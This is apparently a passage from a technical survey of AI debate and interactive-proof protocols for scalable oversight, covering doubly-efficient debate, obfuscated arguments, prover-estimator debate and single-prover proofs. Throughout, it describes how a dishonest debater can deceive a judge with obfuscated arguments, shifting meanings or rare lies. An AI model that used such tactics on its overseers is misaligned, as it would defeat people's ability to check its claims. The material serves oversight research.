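No sample can show that a probability is exactly right, so Alice can always get away with small errors. Over $T$ steps, errors of about $1/T$ each could add up and change the final answer. The theorem therefore requires the instructions to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the result can change when people's judgments change slightly. If $O$ stands for people's actual judgments, instructions are $K$-Lipschitz if, for every input $x$ and any other set of judgments $O'$,

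$$\bigl|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| \;<\; K\cdot\max_z\bigl|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

In words, if the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most some amount, the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than $K$ times that amount.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* contrasts taking the average of many people's answers with asking whether an odd number of them said "yes". Suppose 1,000 people would all answer "no", but each then gains a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" by mistake. The expected average rises from 0 to only 0.001, while the probability of an odd number of "yes" answers rises from 0 to about 0.43, so $K$ is at least 430 for the odd-number question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider it almost meaningless to ask a question if one person's mistake can reverse the answer.

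$K$ determines how precisely the verifier has to check a challenged probability. The protocol sets $d = 150K$, rounded up, and Bob wins a challenge if the sample differs from Alice's figure by at least $1/(4d)$. If Alice is off by $3/(4d)$ or more at some step, Bob almost certainly notices and wins the challenge. If all her errors are smaller than that, the debate goes as it would have gone with people whose answers had slightly different probabilities, and the Lipschitz condition keeps the effect on the final answer below $1/150$. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by challenging an honest Alice, because the sample will almost certainly support her. If the instructions give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability.

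The table compares the costs, leaving out constant factors. $S$ is the size of the machine's memory.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed judgments | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | constant |
| Cross-examination, fixed judgments | $T\log T$ | $l\log T$ | constant |
| Cross-examination, random judgments | $K^2T\log T$ | $K^2 + l\log T$ | $K^2$ |

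The number of questions in the last row doesn't grow with $T$ if $K$ stays fixed, but the constant factor is very large. A challenge takes $192\,d^2\ln 100$ answers, which is about 20 million for $K=1$. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error than the one in the proof, reduces this by a factor of six, to about 3.3 million. Everyone asked considers the same short question, but a challenge needs far more people than a full review of the contract would. At this level of precision, the protocol saves human effort only on tasks with many millions of judgments. To save effort on smaller tasks, a developer would have to accept a less precise check than the theorem guarantees.

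The contract review also fails the Lipschitz condition badly, because a single "no" is enough to reject the whole contract. If every clause is sound but each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being "no" by mistake, the instructions reject the contract 63% of the time, so $K$ is at least 6,300. Taking the majority of eleven people's answers to each question would make the review much less sensitive, and $K$ would fall below 10 in the case where everyone would approve every clause. The contract example is therefore convincing when judgments are fixed, but when they are random, the instructions have to be written so that isolated mistakes don't change the result.

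*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* translates the main proof into the language of the proof checker Lean and verifies that the honest side wins often enough. It counts oracle queries but not other computing steps or memory. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so the checked proof does not include the coin flip between separate copies.

### Claims supported by a witness

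So far the instructions have led directly to an answer. The paper also has a version of each cross-examination protocol for instructions that check a proposed solution, which is often easier than finding one. Alice first presents the proposed solution, called a witness, and the debate then proceeds as before, with the witness as part of the input.

In the caffeine example, the researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn, without saying how to find out. Alice's witness is a research plan with a justification for each step. The instructions are to check that every step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. If the request is to draft a contract that meets a client's needs, the contract itself can be the witness.

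If no valid witness exists, whatever Alice presents will fail the check, and Bob can show this by checking that one witness, without searching through the others. Alice may have to search for a valid witness, but the theorem leaves this work out of her time limit by assuming that she already has one if one exists. Without that assumption, her defeat shows only that the witness she presented was invalid, not that no valid witness exists.

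### Supervising the steps as well as the answer

Developers can reward a model for its final answer or for the reasoning that leads to it. Rewarding only the answer works badly when people can't tell whether it is right. For example, a contract may look fine to someone who skims it. With process-based feedback, people instead judge each step of the reasoning, which would again take 10,000 judgments in the contract example.

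Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe their protocols as a form of process-based feedback. A person judges only one step, but Alice doesn't know which step Bob will challenge, so a mistake in any of them can make her lose the debate. The theorem guarantees that the debater with the right answer has a feasible strategy that wins more often than not against any opponent, but not that training will find it.

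This feedback applies to the transcript that Alice writes, which need not describe how she reached her answer. A model might recognise a bad clause immediately and work out the argument for the transcript afterwards. This makes no difference to the theorem, because a correct transcript establishes the answer however the model arrived at it. Developers who want to know what the model was actually doing would need other evidence.

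### The whole argument has to be written out

The honest debater's time limit depends on $T$, the number of steps in an argument that people could judge from beginning to end. The original theorem allowed debaters unlimited computing power and covered exponentially long computations that nobody could write out. The 2023 theorems don't cover those, and even a feasible computation may be too long if a person must be able to judge every step.

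*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about extending the model, considers whether such an argument must exist. Human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, so by a widely held thesis in computer science, translating one into steps of the other should lengthen it only polynomially. But a polynomial can be as large as $n^{100}$. For example, a model trained on millions of court cases might immediately detect that judges read a certain phrase against the party who drafted it. An argument that a person could check without trusting the model's intuition might have to cover a great many of those cases.

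*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model that has written a large software change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A human programmer would normally explain only the parts that a reviewer questioned.

Debaters could try to do the same. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps that make sense to her, and each would take another 100 to explain to a person. Writing everything out would take 10,000 steps, but if she writes only the short version and then explains the one step Bob challenges, she writes 200. This works only if Bob knows which of the 100 steps to challenge, and Alice may be able to construct a false argument in which neither of them can tell which step is wrong.

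## Obfuscated arguments and the protocols of 2025 and 2026 that answer them

Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*, in December 2020. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, and so that at least one step is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano came across the problem in debates between people, after fixing several simpler problems.

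### People debating physics

The experiments began at OpenAI in 2019. Barnes and colleagues used human debaters to find out which rules would let a judge get correct answers from experts. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. For example, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts? It stays the same, because the floating cube already displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

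Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. Barnes and colleagues then required debaters to break their arguments into separate claims and settle the debate on one of them.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water than before, but this doesn't imply a spill. If "the iceberg" includes the air, the total displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the trick was hard to explain in a few hundred characters.

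### Questioning an isolated copy

Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule that lets a debater question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made a particular statement. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adapt its answers to the debater's current argument.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the argument counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the range contains only one prime, 7. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

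This applies the 1988 idea of isolated provers to debate. The copy plays the same role as the second prover in the clause-and-variable game, whose possible answers form a fixed table because it doesn't know what the first prover was asked. People can't be copied, so for human debates the researchers proposed teams of two. One member stays out of the room, then sees only the part of the debate up to the disputed statement before answering questions.

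If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A dishonest debater who defends an exponentially long computation must answer questions about any part of it consistently. The honest debater is a copy of the same model and can predict those answers, so it can steer the debate to a step where they are wrong. Barnes and colleagues called their rule cross-examination. In the later protocols of that name, Alice instead writes out the whole computation, which commits her to it in the same way.

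The rule might make training unstable, because a debater has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no private way to agree on one. They suspected that the game had no equilibrium.

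### Why this was not enough

Questioning a copy reveals inconsistent answers, but a debater can be consistent and still wrong. Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

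Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of them, but he has to guess which, because if he could always tell, he could factor the number. Each round halves the range he picks. After 20 rounds, the chance that he has picked the range with the factor every time is 1 in 1,048,576, and it would take about 1,000 rounds to reach a single number. A copy of Alice would also say that neither range contains a factor, which doesn't help him.

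They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof of the primality test. Their more general method works for any false statement $F$, at least in formal logic. Alice picks a statement $P$ that has about a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows. She makes two claims:

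- $P$ is true.
- If $P$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If $P$ is false, the first claim is false, and the second holds because its condition is never met. If $P$ is true, the second is false. Since neither debater knows whether $P$ is true, neither knows which claim to challenge.

To defend a claim $P$, Alice picks another uncertain statement $Q$ and claims both that $Q$ implies $P$ and that $P$ is true if $Q$ implies $P$. If $P$ is false, exactly one of these new claims is false, and which one depends on whether $Q$ is true. Alice can defend each new claim in the same way, so each level doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and Bob's chance of picking the false one is 1 in 1,024.

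In a debate about physics, Alice chooses subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make and that have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She may end up defending something true, or she may collect enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

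Judges can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew diagrams of two honest arguments that already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. In the claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most 4 percentage points, 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. (They had screened the judges with a short test, accepting people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.)

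Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a randomized verifier checks a single written proof of polynomial length. The second debater then doesn't let the judge settle any questions that a written proof couldn't. A judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion can be false only when the argument has many flaws.

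One possible solution was to test whether Alice knew the answers she claimed to know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which Bob multiplies two primes of his choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably can't answer the similar questions in her argument either. For this to work, Bob must be able to generate hard questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows. This is easy for factoring but not for the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, where producing a question and its answer together can be as hard as solving the puzzle. The fresh copy might also say "I don't know" for an unrelated reason.

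### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a different solution, prover-estimator debate, in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do reliably if neither of them knows where the flaw is.

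1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The verifier draws "true" or "false" at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
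4. The verifier draws one combination at random using these probabilities, and works out whether the claim would be true if that combination were correct. It scores this as 1 for true and 0 for false and subtracts Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice gains the difference if she said "too low", loses it if she said "too high", and gets nothing if she said "about right".
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob has just given it.
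6. After $d$ levels, the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge. The verifier scores Alice as in step 4, with the person's answer in place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 3 requires combinations because the subclaims may depend on each other. In the logic example, Bob may be completely unsure which of two claims is false but still know that they can't both be true.

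To see how this deals with an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice makes a false claim that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. Every combination drawn in step 4 then makes the claim false, as he said it would be. Bob has given each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 if it is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average she gets

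$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

She does no better by saying that 99% is too high.

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she says that 99% is too low and gains only 0.01 for being right. Bob told a large lie about the claim, but he spread it over 100 subclaims, so he is only slightly wrong about each.

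### The stability condition

To prevent this, the protocol requires arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the subclaims. Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and $f(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every random list $z'$ in which each answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

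$$\Pr[f(z') \ne f(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

This must hold no matter how the errors are correlated. In the example with 100 subclaims, making one randomly chosen answer wrong gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and always reverses the conclusion, so $\rho$ must be at least 100. By contrast, suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If those errors are spread evenly over the studies that support the drug, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so $\rho = 4$ is enough.

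The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level. If Bob lies at first and gives accurate probabilities later, his answers become inconsistent, and the larger stakes make him lose more than he gained by lying. So if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is $\rho$-stable, telling the truth earns her at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. With $\rho = 4$ and one level, this minimum is $1/16$, or 0.0625, compared with 0.01 in the example above.

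Alice earns less by lying, because for any strategy she uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or contain subclaims that nobody can answer. Stability is therefore needed only for honest arguments to succeed.

Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$. With $q = 10$ subclaims per level, this is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when $q$ is very small. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the true answers, and it shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. But making the corrections requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists,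 but training would have to find him some other way.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

The proof constructs Bob's strategy in response to one fixed strategy for Alice, so the guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than $1 - 5\varepsilon$, provided that the share of questions on which she lacks an answer to some subclaim is at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and the share on which she lacks a stable argument is also at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, she is right more than 95% of the time, but with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the guarantee requires that she lack a stable argument on at most 1 question in 25,600.

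The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may get away with a lie on a particular question as long as she does so rarely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against someone who has learned to respond to her current strategy.

The 2025 version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, which made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it by using the overall probability that each answer is wrong instead.

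Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the original version of the protocol in a blog post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied in the comments that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes had wanted a way to accept honest arguments of the same form. Any proof that needs every step to be correct fails the stability condition, even if both debaters are sure it is right. Barnes also thought that the general method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work in practice, and that honest debaters in the physics experiments could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence.

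Irving agreed with Barnes that the paper should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. In another reply, he explained that both debaters need the same knowledge and intuitions. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she may be able to follow arguments that he can't.

The stability condition may be avoidable for mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. Many arguments in science and law combine several pieces of uncertain evidence and may well be stable, but nobody has shown how often this is true for the questions people would want to use debate on.

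### Sampling the evidence

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. They had noticed that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which theorists use to study how many questions a randomised verifier must ask to check an untrusted proof.

In their example, an AI agent, Alice, has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support the assumption.

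Bob picks one of the 66 papers at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of these with probability at least $17/66$, slightly more than 1/4, without needing to know which papers are bad.

If Alice cites only 50 of the 99 papers, a single bad one would reverse the majority, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her case is too sensitive, and if he does, she loses immediately.

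Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to other ways of combining evidence. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

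When Alice cites 66 papers, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of them, so giving each paper a weight of $1/17$ ensures that every block has a weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the papers is $66/17$, or about 3.9. If Bob chooses subclaims in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the total weight.

| Alice's case | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, if her conclusion is false |
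|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 66 of 99 papers cited | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority needed, 50 of 99 papers cited | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 papers needed, all 99 cited | 99 | at least 1% |

The debate then works as follows, with a limit $\rho$ on sensitivity set in advance.

1. Alice states her answer to the original question.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
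3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her case. If it is above $\rho$, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it by returning to step 2.
5. After $d$ levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

If Alice's answer at one level is false, her answers to the subclaims must include enough errors to change the conclusion. These errors form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one with probability at least $1/\rho$. When he does, the next level starts with a false answer. After $d$ levels, the person sees a false answer and Alice loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, whatever strategy she uses.

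With three levels and a limit of 4, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that Alice is dishonest or lacks such an argument. Running the debate 293 times raises the probability of catching a false answer to at least 99%. For a question of length $n$, Li and colleagues use about $\rho^d \log n$ runs, which makes the chance of missing a false answer very small. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full argument has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims at the bottom level.

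The 293 runs need 293 human judgments. Alice also has to answer $3 \times 99 = 297$ subclaims in each run, or about 87,000 in total, so the debaters save less work than the human judges do. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out the full argument. The number of runs also grows quickly with depth, and ten levels would require at least $4^{10}$, or about a million, although the full argument would have about $9 \times 10^{19}$ claims at the bottom.

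### A stronger guarantee

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee applies to every individual question, so Alice can't choose a few on which to lie safely. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters. If a suitable argument exists and Alice can answer its subclaims, she wins by presenting it honestly, whatever Bob does. If her answer is false, Bob can follow the sampling rule without adapting to her strategy and expose her with high probability over enough runs. They expect this to make training more stable.

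Bob also no longer needs a probability for every combination of subclaims. For a majority vote, he can work out the weights by counting. For more complicated rules, the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with $q$, and finding the best weights may then be difficult.

This protocol accepts an obfuscated argument only if the argument is also robust. Alice's argument about the factors of RSA-2048 fails if any one range contains a factor, so with 99 ranges its sensitivity is 99, and Bob can reject it without knowing anything about factoring. But he can also reject an honest 99-step proof for the same reason. Raising the limit to 99 would allow both, but would require about as many runs as there are claims in the full argument. Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate therefore applies here too.

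### Why a better protocol needs more than answers

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole argument in advance. It assumes that every bottom-level claim involves a different question and that every step has sensitivity at least $\rho$.

Suppose the checker asks the oracle at most $m$ questions. There is always a set of answers that would reverse the correct conclusion if they changed, but that the checker asks about with probability at most $m/\rho^d$, so it will probably miss the change. To be right at least 99% of the time with both the original and the changed answers, the checker must ask at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ questions. For a sensitivity of $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ levels, that is 63 questions.

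Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this lower bound even though it needs only one human judgment, because the bound also counts Bob's own predictions of what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to make one for every step.

To go further, a protocol would have to use more than people's answers to individual questions. The proof that IP = PSPACE does this for ordinary computation by turning the formula itself into algebra. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, because this would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether weaker access would be enough, or whether Bob could exploit Alice's limited computing power.

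In their protocol, Bob uses no knowledge of the subject that the verifier lacks. He measures how sensitive the argument is and picks a subclaim at random, which the verifier could do itself whenever the weights are easy to calculate. The worst-case guarantee doesn't require Bob to know where the flaw is, but if he does, he can pick the subclaim that contains it. This doesn't hurt an honest Alice, who wins whichever subclaim he picks. A special case of the same sensitivity condition appears in the single-prover protocols that Chen, Kalai and Xi proposed in 2026.

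## Single-prover proofs that use human judgment, 2026

A verifier that can do the second debater's job itself, as it often can in the protocol of Li and colleagues, may not need a second debater. Earlier in 2026, Chen and colleagues had published protocols in which a single prover does the work and the verifier asks people about a small sample of the judgments that the work relies on.

### The case against a second prover

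Debate works only if training makes two models real opponents of roughly equal ability and at least one of them argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues worry most about the last requirement. It depends on the 2018 assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold for only some questions.

Two copies of a model can also make the same wrong prediction about a clause, and then neither challenges it. A verifier that picks clauses to check at random is as likely to check that clause as any other.

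Soundness with a single prover also doesn't depend on how training turns out, because it holds for every possible prover. If training goes badly, the prover may fail to convince the verifier of true claims, which wastes effort but doesn't lead anyone to believe something false. In a debate, however, a weak or uncooperative Bob lets the verifier accept false claims.

### Why one prover is not always enough

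Single-prover proofs for ordinary programs are well developed, and cryptographic versions are widely used. Human judgment, treated as an oracle, is harder to include because the algebra behind IP = PSPACE doesn't work with an arbitrary oracle. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has argued that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team meant this as a rule of thumb for cases where people do the checking.

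Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that no single-prover protocol can meet this demand for all computations. (ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random.) For any $t$, there are $t$-step computations that a verifier cannot check unless it makes a number of oracle queries that is a substantial fraction of $t$. This holds even if the verifier can exchange many messages with the prover and only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

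To illustrate the proof, suppose a computation asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether an odd number of the answers are "yes". The correct output is "odd", and an honest prover convinces a verifier that asks 90 of the questions itself. Now flip one randomly chosen answer, so that "odd" becomes false. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program with the old answer to that question and send the verifier exactly the same messages as before. The verifier asks that question with probability at most 90/10,000, or 0.9%, and otherwise accepts. Cheating this way takes no more computing power than proving honestly, so cryptography doesn't help.

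A competing prover would solve the problem, because it knows the new answer and can tell the verifier which question to ask. With one prover, the only solution is to restrict the computation or the oracle, and Chen and colleagues do each in turn.

### Checking a sample of the answers

A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers leaves the result the same. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, correct answers to those questions don't count as changes.

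Their simplest protocol for robust computations uses a Merkle tree, the hierarchy of hashes that servers use in refereed delegation.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, records every question with its answer, and sends the verifier a fingerprint of the record.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a record with this fingerprint, and that the computation, if given the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and ends in "yes".
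3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they belong to the record.
4. The verifier puts those questions to people and accepts if every answer matches.

The proof in step 2 involves no human judgment, because the answers are now ordinary data. A dishonest prover can therefore lie only in the answers, and because of robustness, it must falsify more than a share $\varepsilon$ of them. The fingerprint stops it from changing the record after it learns which entries the verifier will check.

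If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the verifier asks people 40 questions, and a false claim passes with probability at most $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, plus a negligible chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. With 90 questions, the 13% falls to $0.95^{90}$, just under 1%. Those 90 questions would be enough even for a million answers, because the bound depends only on the share of answers that are false.

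The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers when fewer of them have to be false. The verifier never checks the same answer twice.

| False answers needed to change the result | Chance that 90 random checks find one | Random checks for a 99% chance | Checks if an opponent knows where one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 60% | 448 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 3,689 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 9,900 | 1 |

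The contract review belongs in the last row, where spot checks save almost no questions and doubly-efficient debate needs only one. Even an opponent that found the false answer one time in a hundred would do slightly better than 90 random checks. In the first row, a second prover would save at most 89 questions, and the verifier would have to trust it to point out a false answer.

For some tasks in the first row, the verifier wouldn't need a prover either. It could estimate what percentage of clauses are clear by asking a lawyer about a random sample. A prover becomes useful when combining the answers takes a lot of computing, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

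### How many tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment, since people make mistakes. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works for random mistakes but not always for deliberate ones. Suppose eleven lawyers answer each of the 10,000 questions about the contract. The record now has 110,000 answers, but the prover can still reverse the result by falsifying six of the eleven answers to one question. The share it has to falsify falls from 0.01% to about 0.005%, so asking more people makes the review slightly less robust. Extra answers help only if falsifying one part of the record doesn't settle the result. The paper leaves open how to build in that kind of redundancy.

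The definition is also strict because it covers every input. A majority vote over 10,000 answers doesn't meet it if the answers could split 5,001 to 4,999 on some input.

### Doing without the fingerprint

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two records with the same fingerprint and switch between them, so Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against any prover.

In the easier case, the input fixes all the questions in advance, as in the contract review. There, the contract and the lawyers' opinions determine the true record, so the prover doesn't have to commit to one. The verifier uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which it reads only a few entries of a long record and must reject only if the record is far from every record that would pass. When the claim is false, robustness guarantees that the true record is this far away, because every record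 that leads to "yes" differs from it in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of its entries.

The verifier still has to read those few entries correctly. For each one, the prover sends a question and an answer. The verifier checks the answer by asking a person the question. A second, ordinary interactive proof confirms that this question occurs at this position in the computation. For example, if the prover claims that entry 7,318 is the third question about clause 1,464, the verifier can confirm this from the contract and the instructions.

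The second proof no longer works when questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a reviewer first asks whether a study has a flaw and then asks a different follow-up question depending on the reply. To confirm that the prover has sent the right follow-up, the verifier needs the true reply to the first question. With several levels of follow-ups, it works backwards:

1. At the start, the prover sends a checksum of its record for each level of questions.
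2. A proof of proximity shows that the full record leads to "yes" and matches the checksums. The verifier reads a few entries from every level and puts their questions to people.
3. Another proof of proximity shows that the last-level questions it has just read follow from the answers at earlier levels. This requires reading a few more entries from those levels. The verifier repeats the step for each earlier level in turn.
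4. The first-level questions depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof confirms them.

Without the checksums, the prover could cheat in step 3. The proof of proximity shows only that the questions follow from *some* record close to the true one. There may be many such records, each leading to different follow-up questions, and the prover could choose one after learning which entries the verifier wants. The checksum comes from an error-correcting code, which ensures that any two different records close to the true one have different checksums. Sending the checksum first therefore limits the prover to at most one record per level.

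Small deviations at different levels can add up, so the verifier divides its allowance $\varepsilon$ among the $d$ levels and therefore has to read more entries as $d$ grows. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. A false claim passes the first two protocols with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$. $D$ is the depth of the circuit that carries out the computation.

| Setting | Sound against | Questions to people | Rounds |
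|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | any prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
| Robust, later questions depend on answers | any prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, with a fingerprint | provers that cannot break the cryptography | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1 | logarithmic |

The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of answers in the record, $\ell$, but the verifier's computing time does in the first two protocols. That time includes a term of about $\varepsilon\ell D$, partly because the checksums must be long enough to distinguish records that differ in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their entries. These protocols therefore save human effort more reliably than they save computation.

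### Oracles with algebraic structure

The result in the last row of the table covers computations whose outcome a single false answer could reverse. But it requires the oracle itself to be a low-degree polynomial, which the verifier can query at any number, not just at encoded questions.

Suppose the oracle squares its input and the computation asks it about 1, 2 and 3. The correct answers are 1, 4 and 9, which lie on the curve $z^2$. A prover that wants the third answer to be 10 needs another curve, and the simplest is

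$$z^2 + \tfrac12(z-1)(z-2).$$

This agrees with $z^2$ only at 1 and 2. At $z=10$, for instance, it equals 136 instead of 100. By changing one answer, the prover has made almost every other point on the curve wrong, so one check at a random point will probably expose the change.

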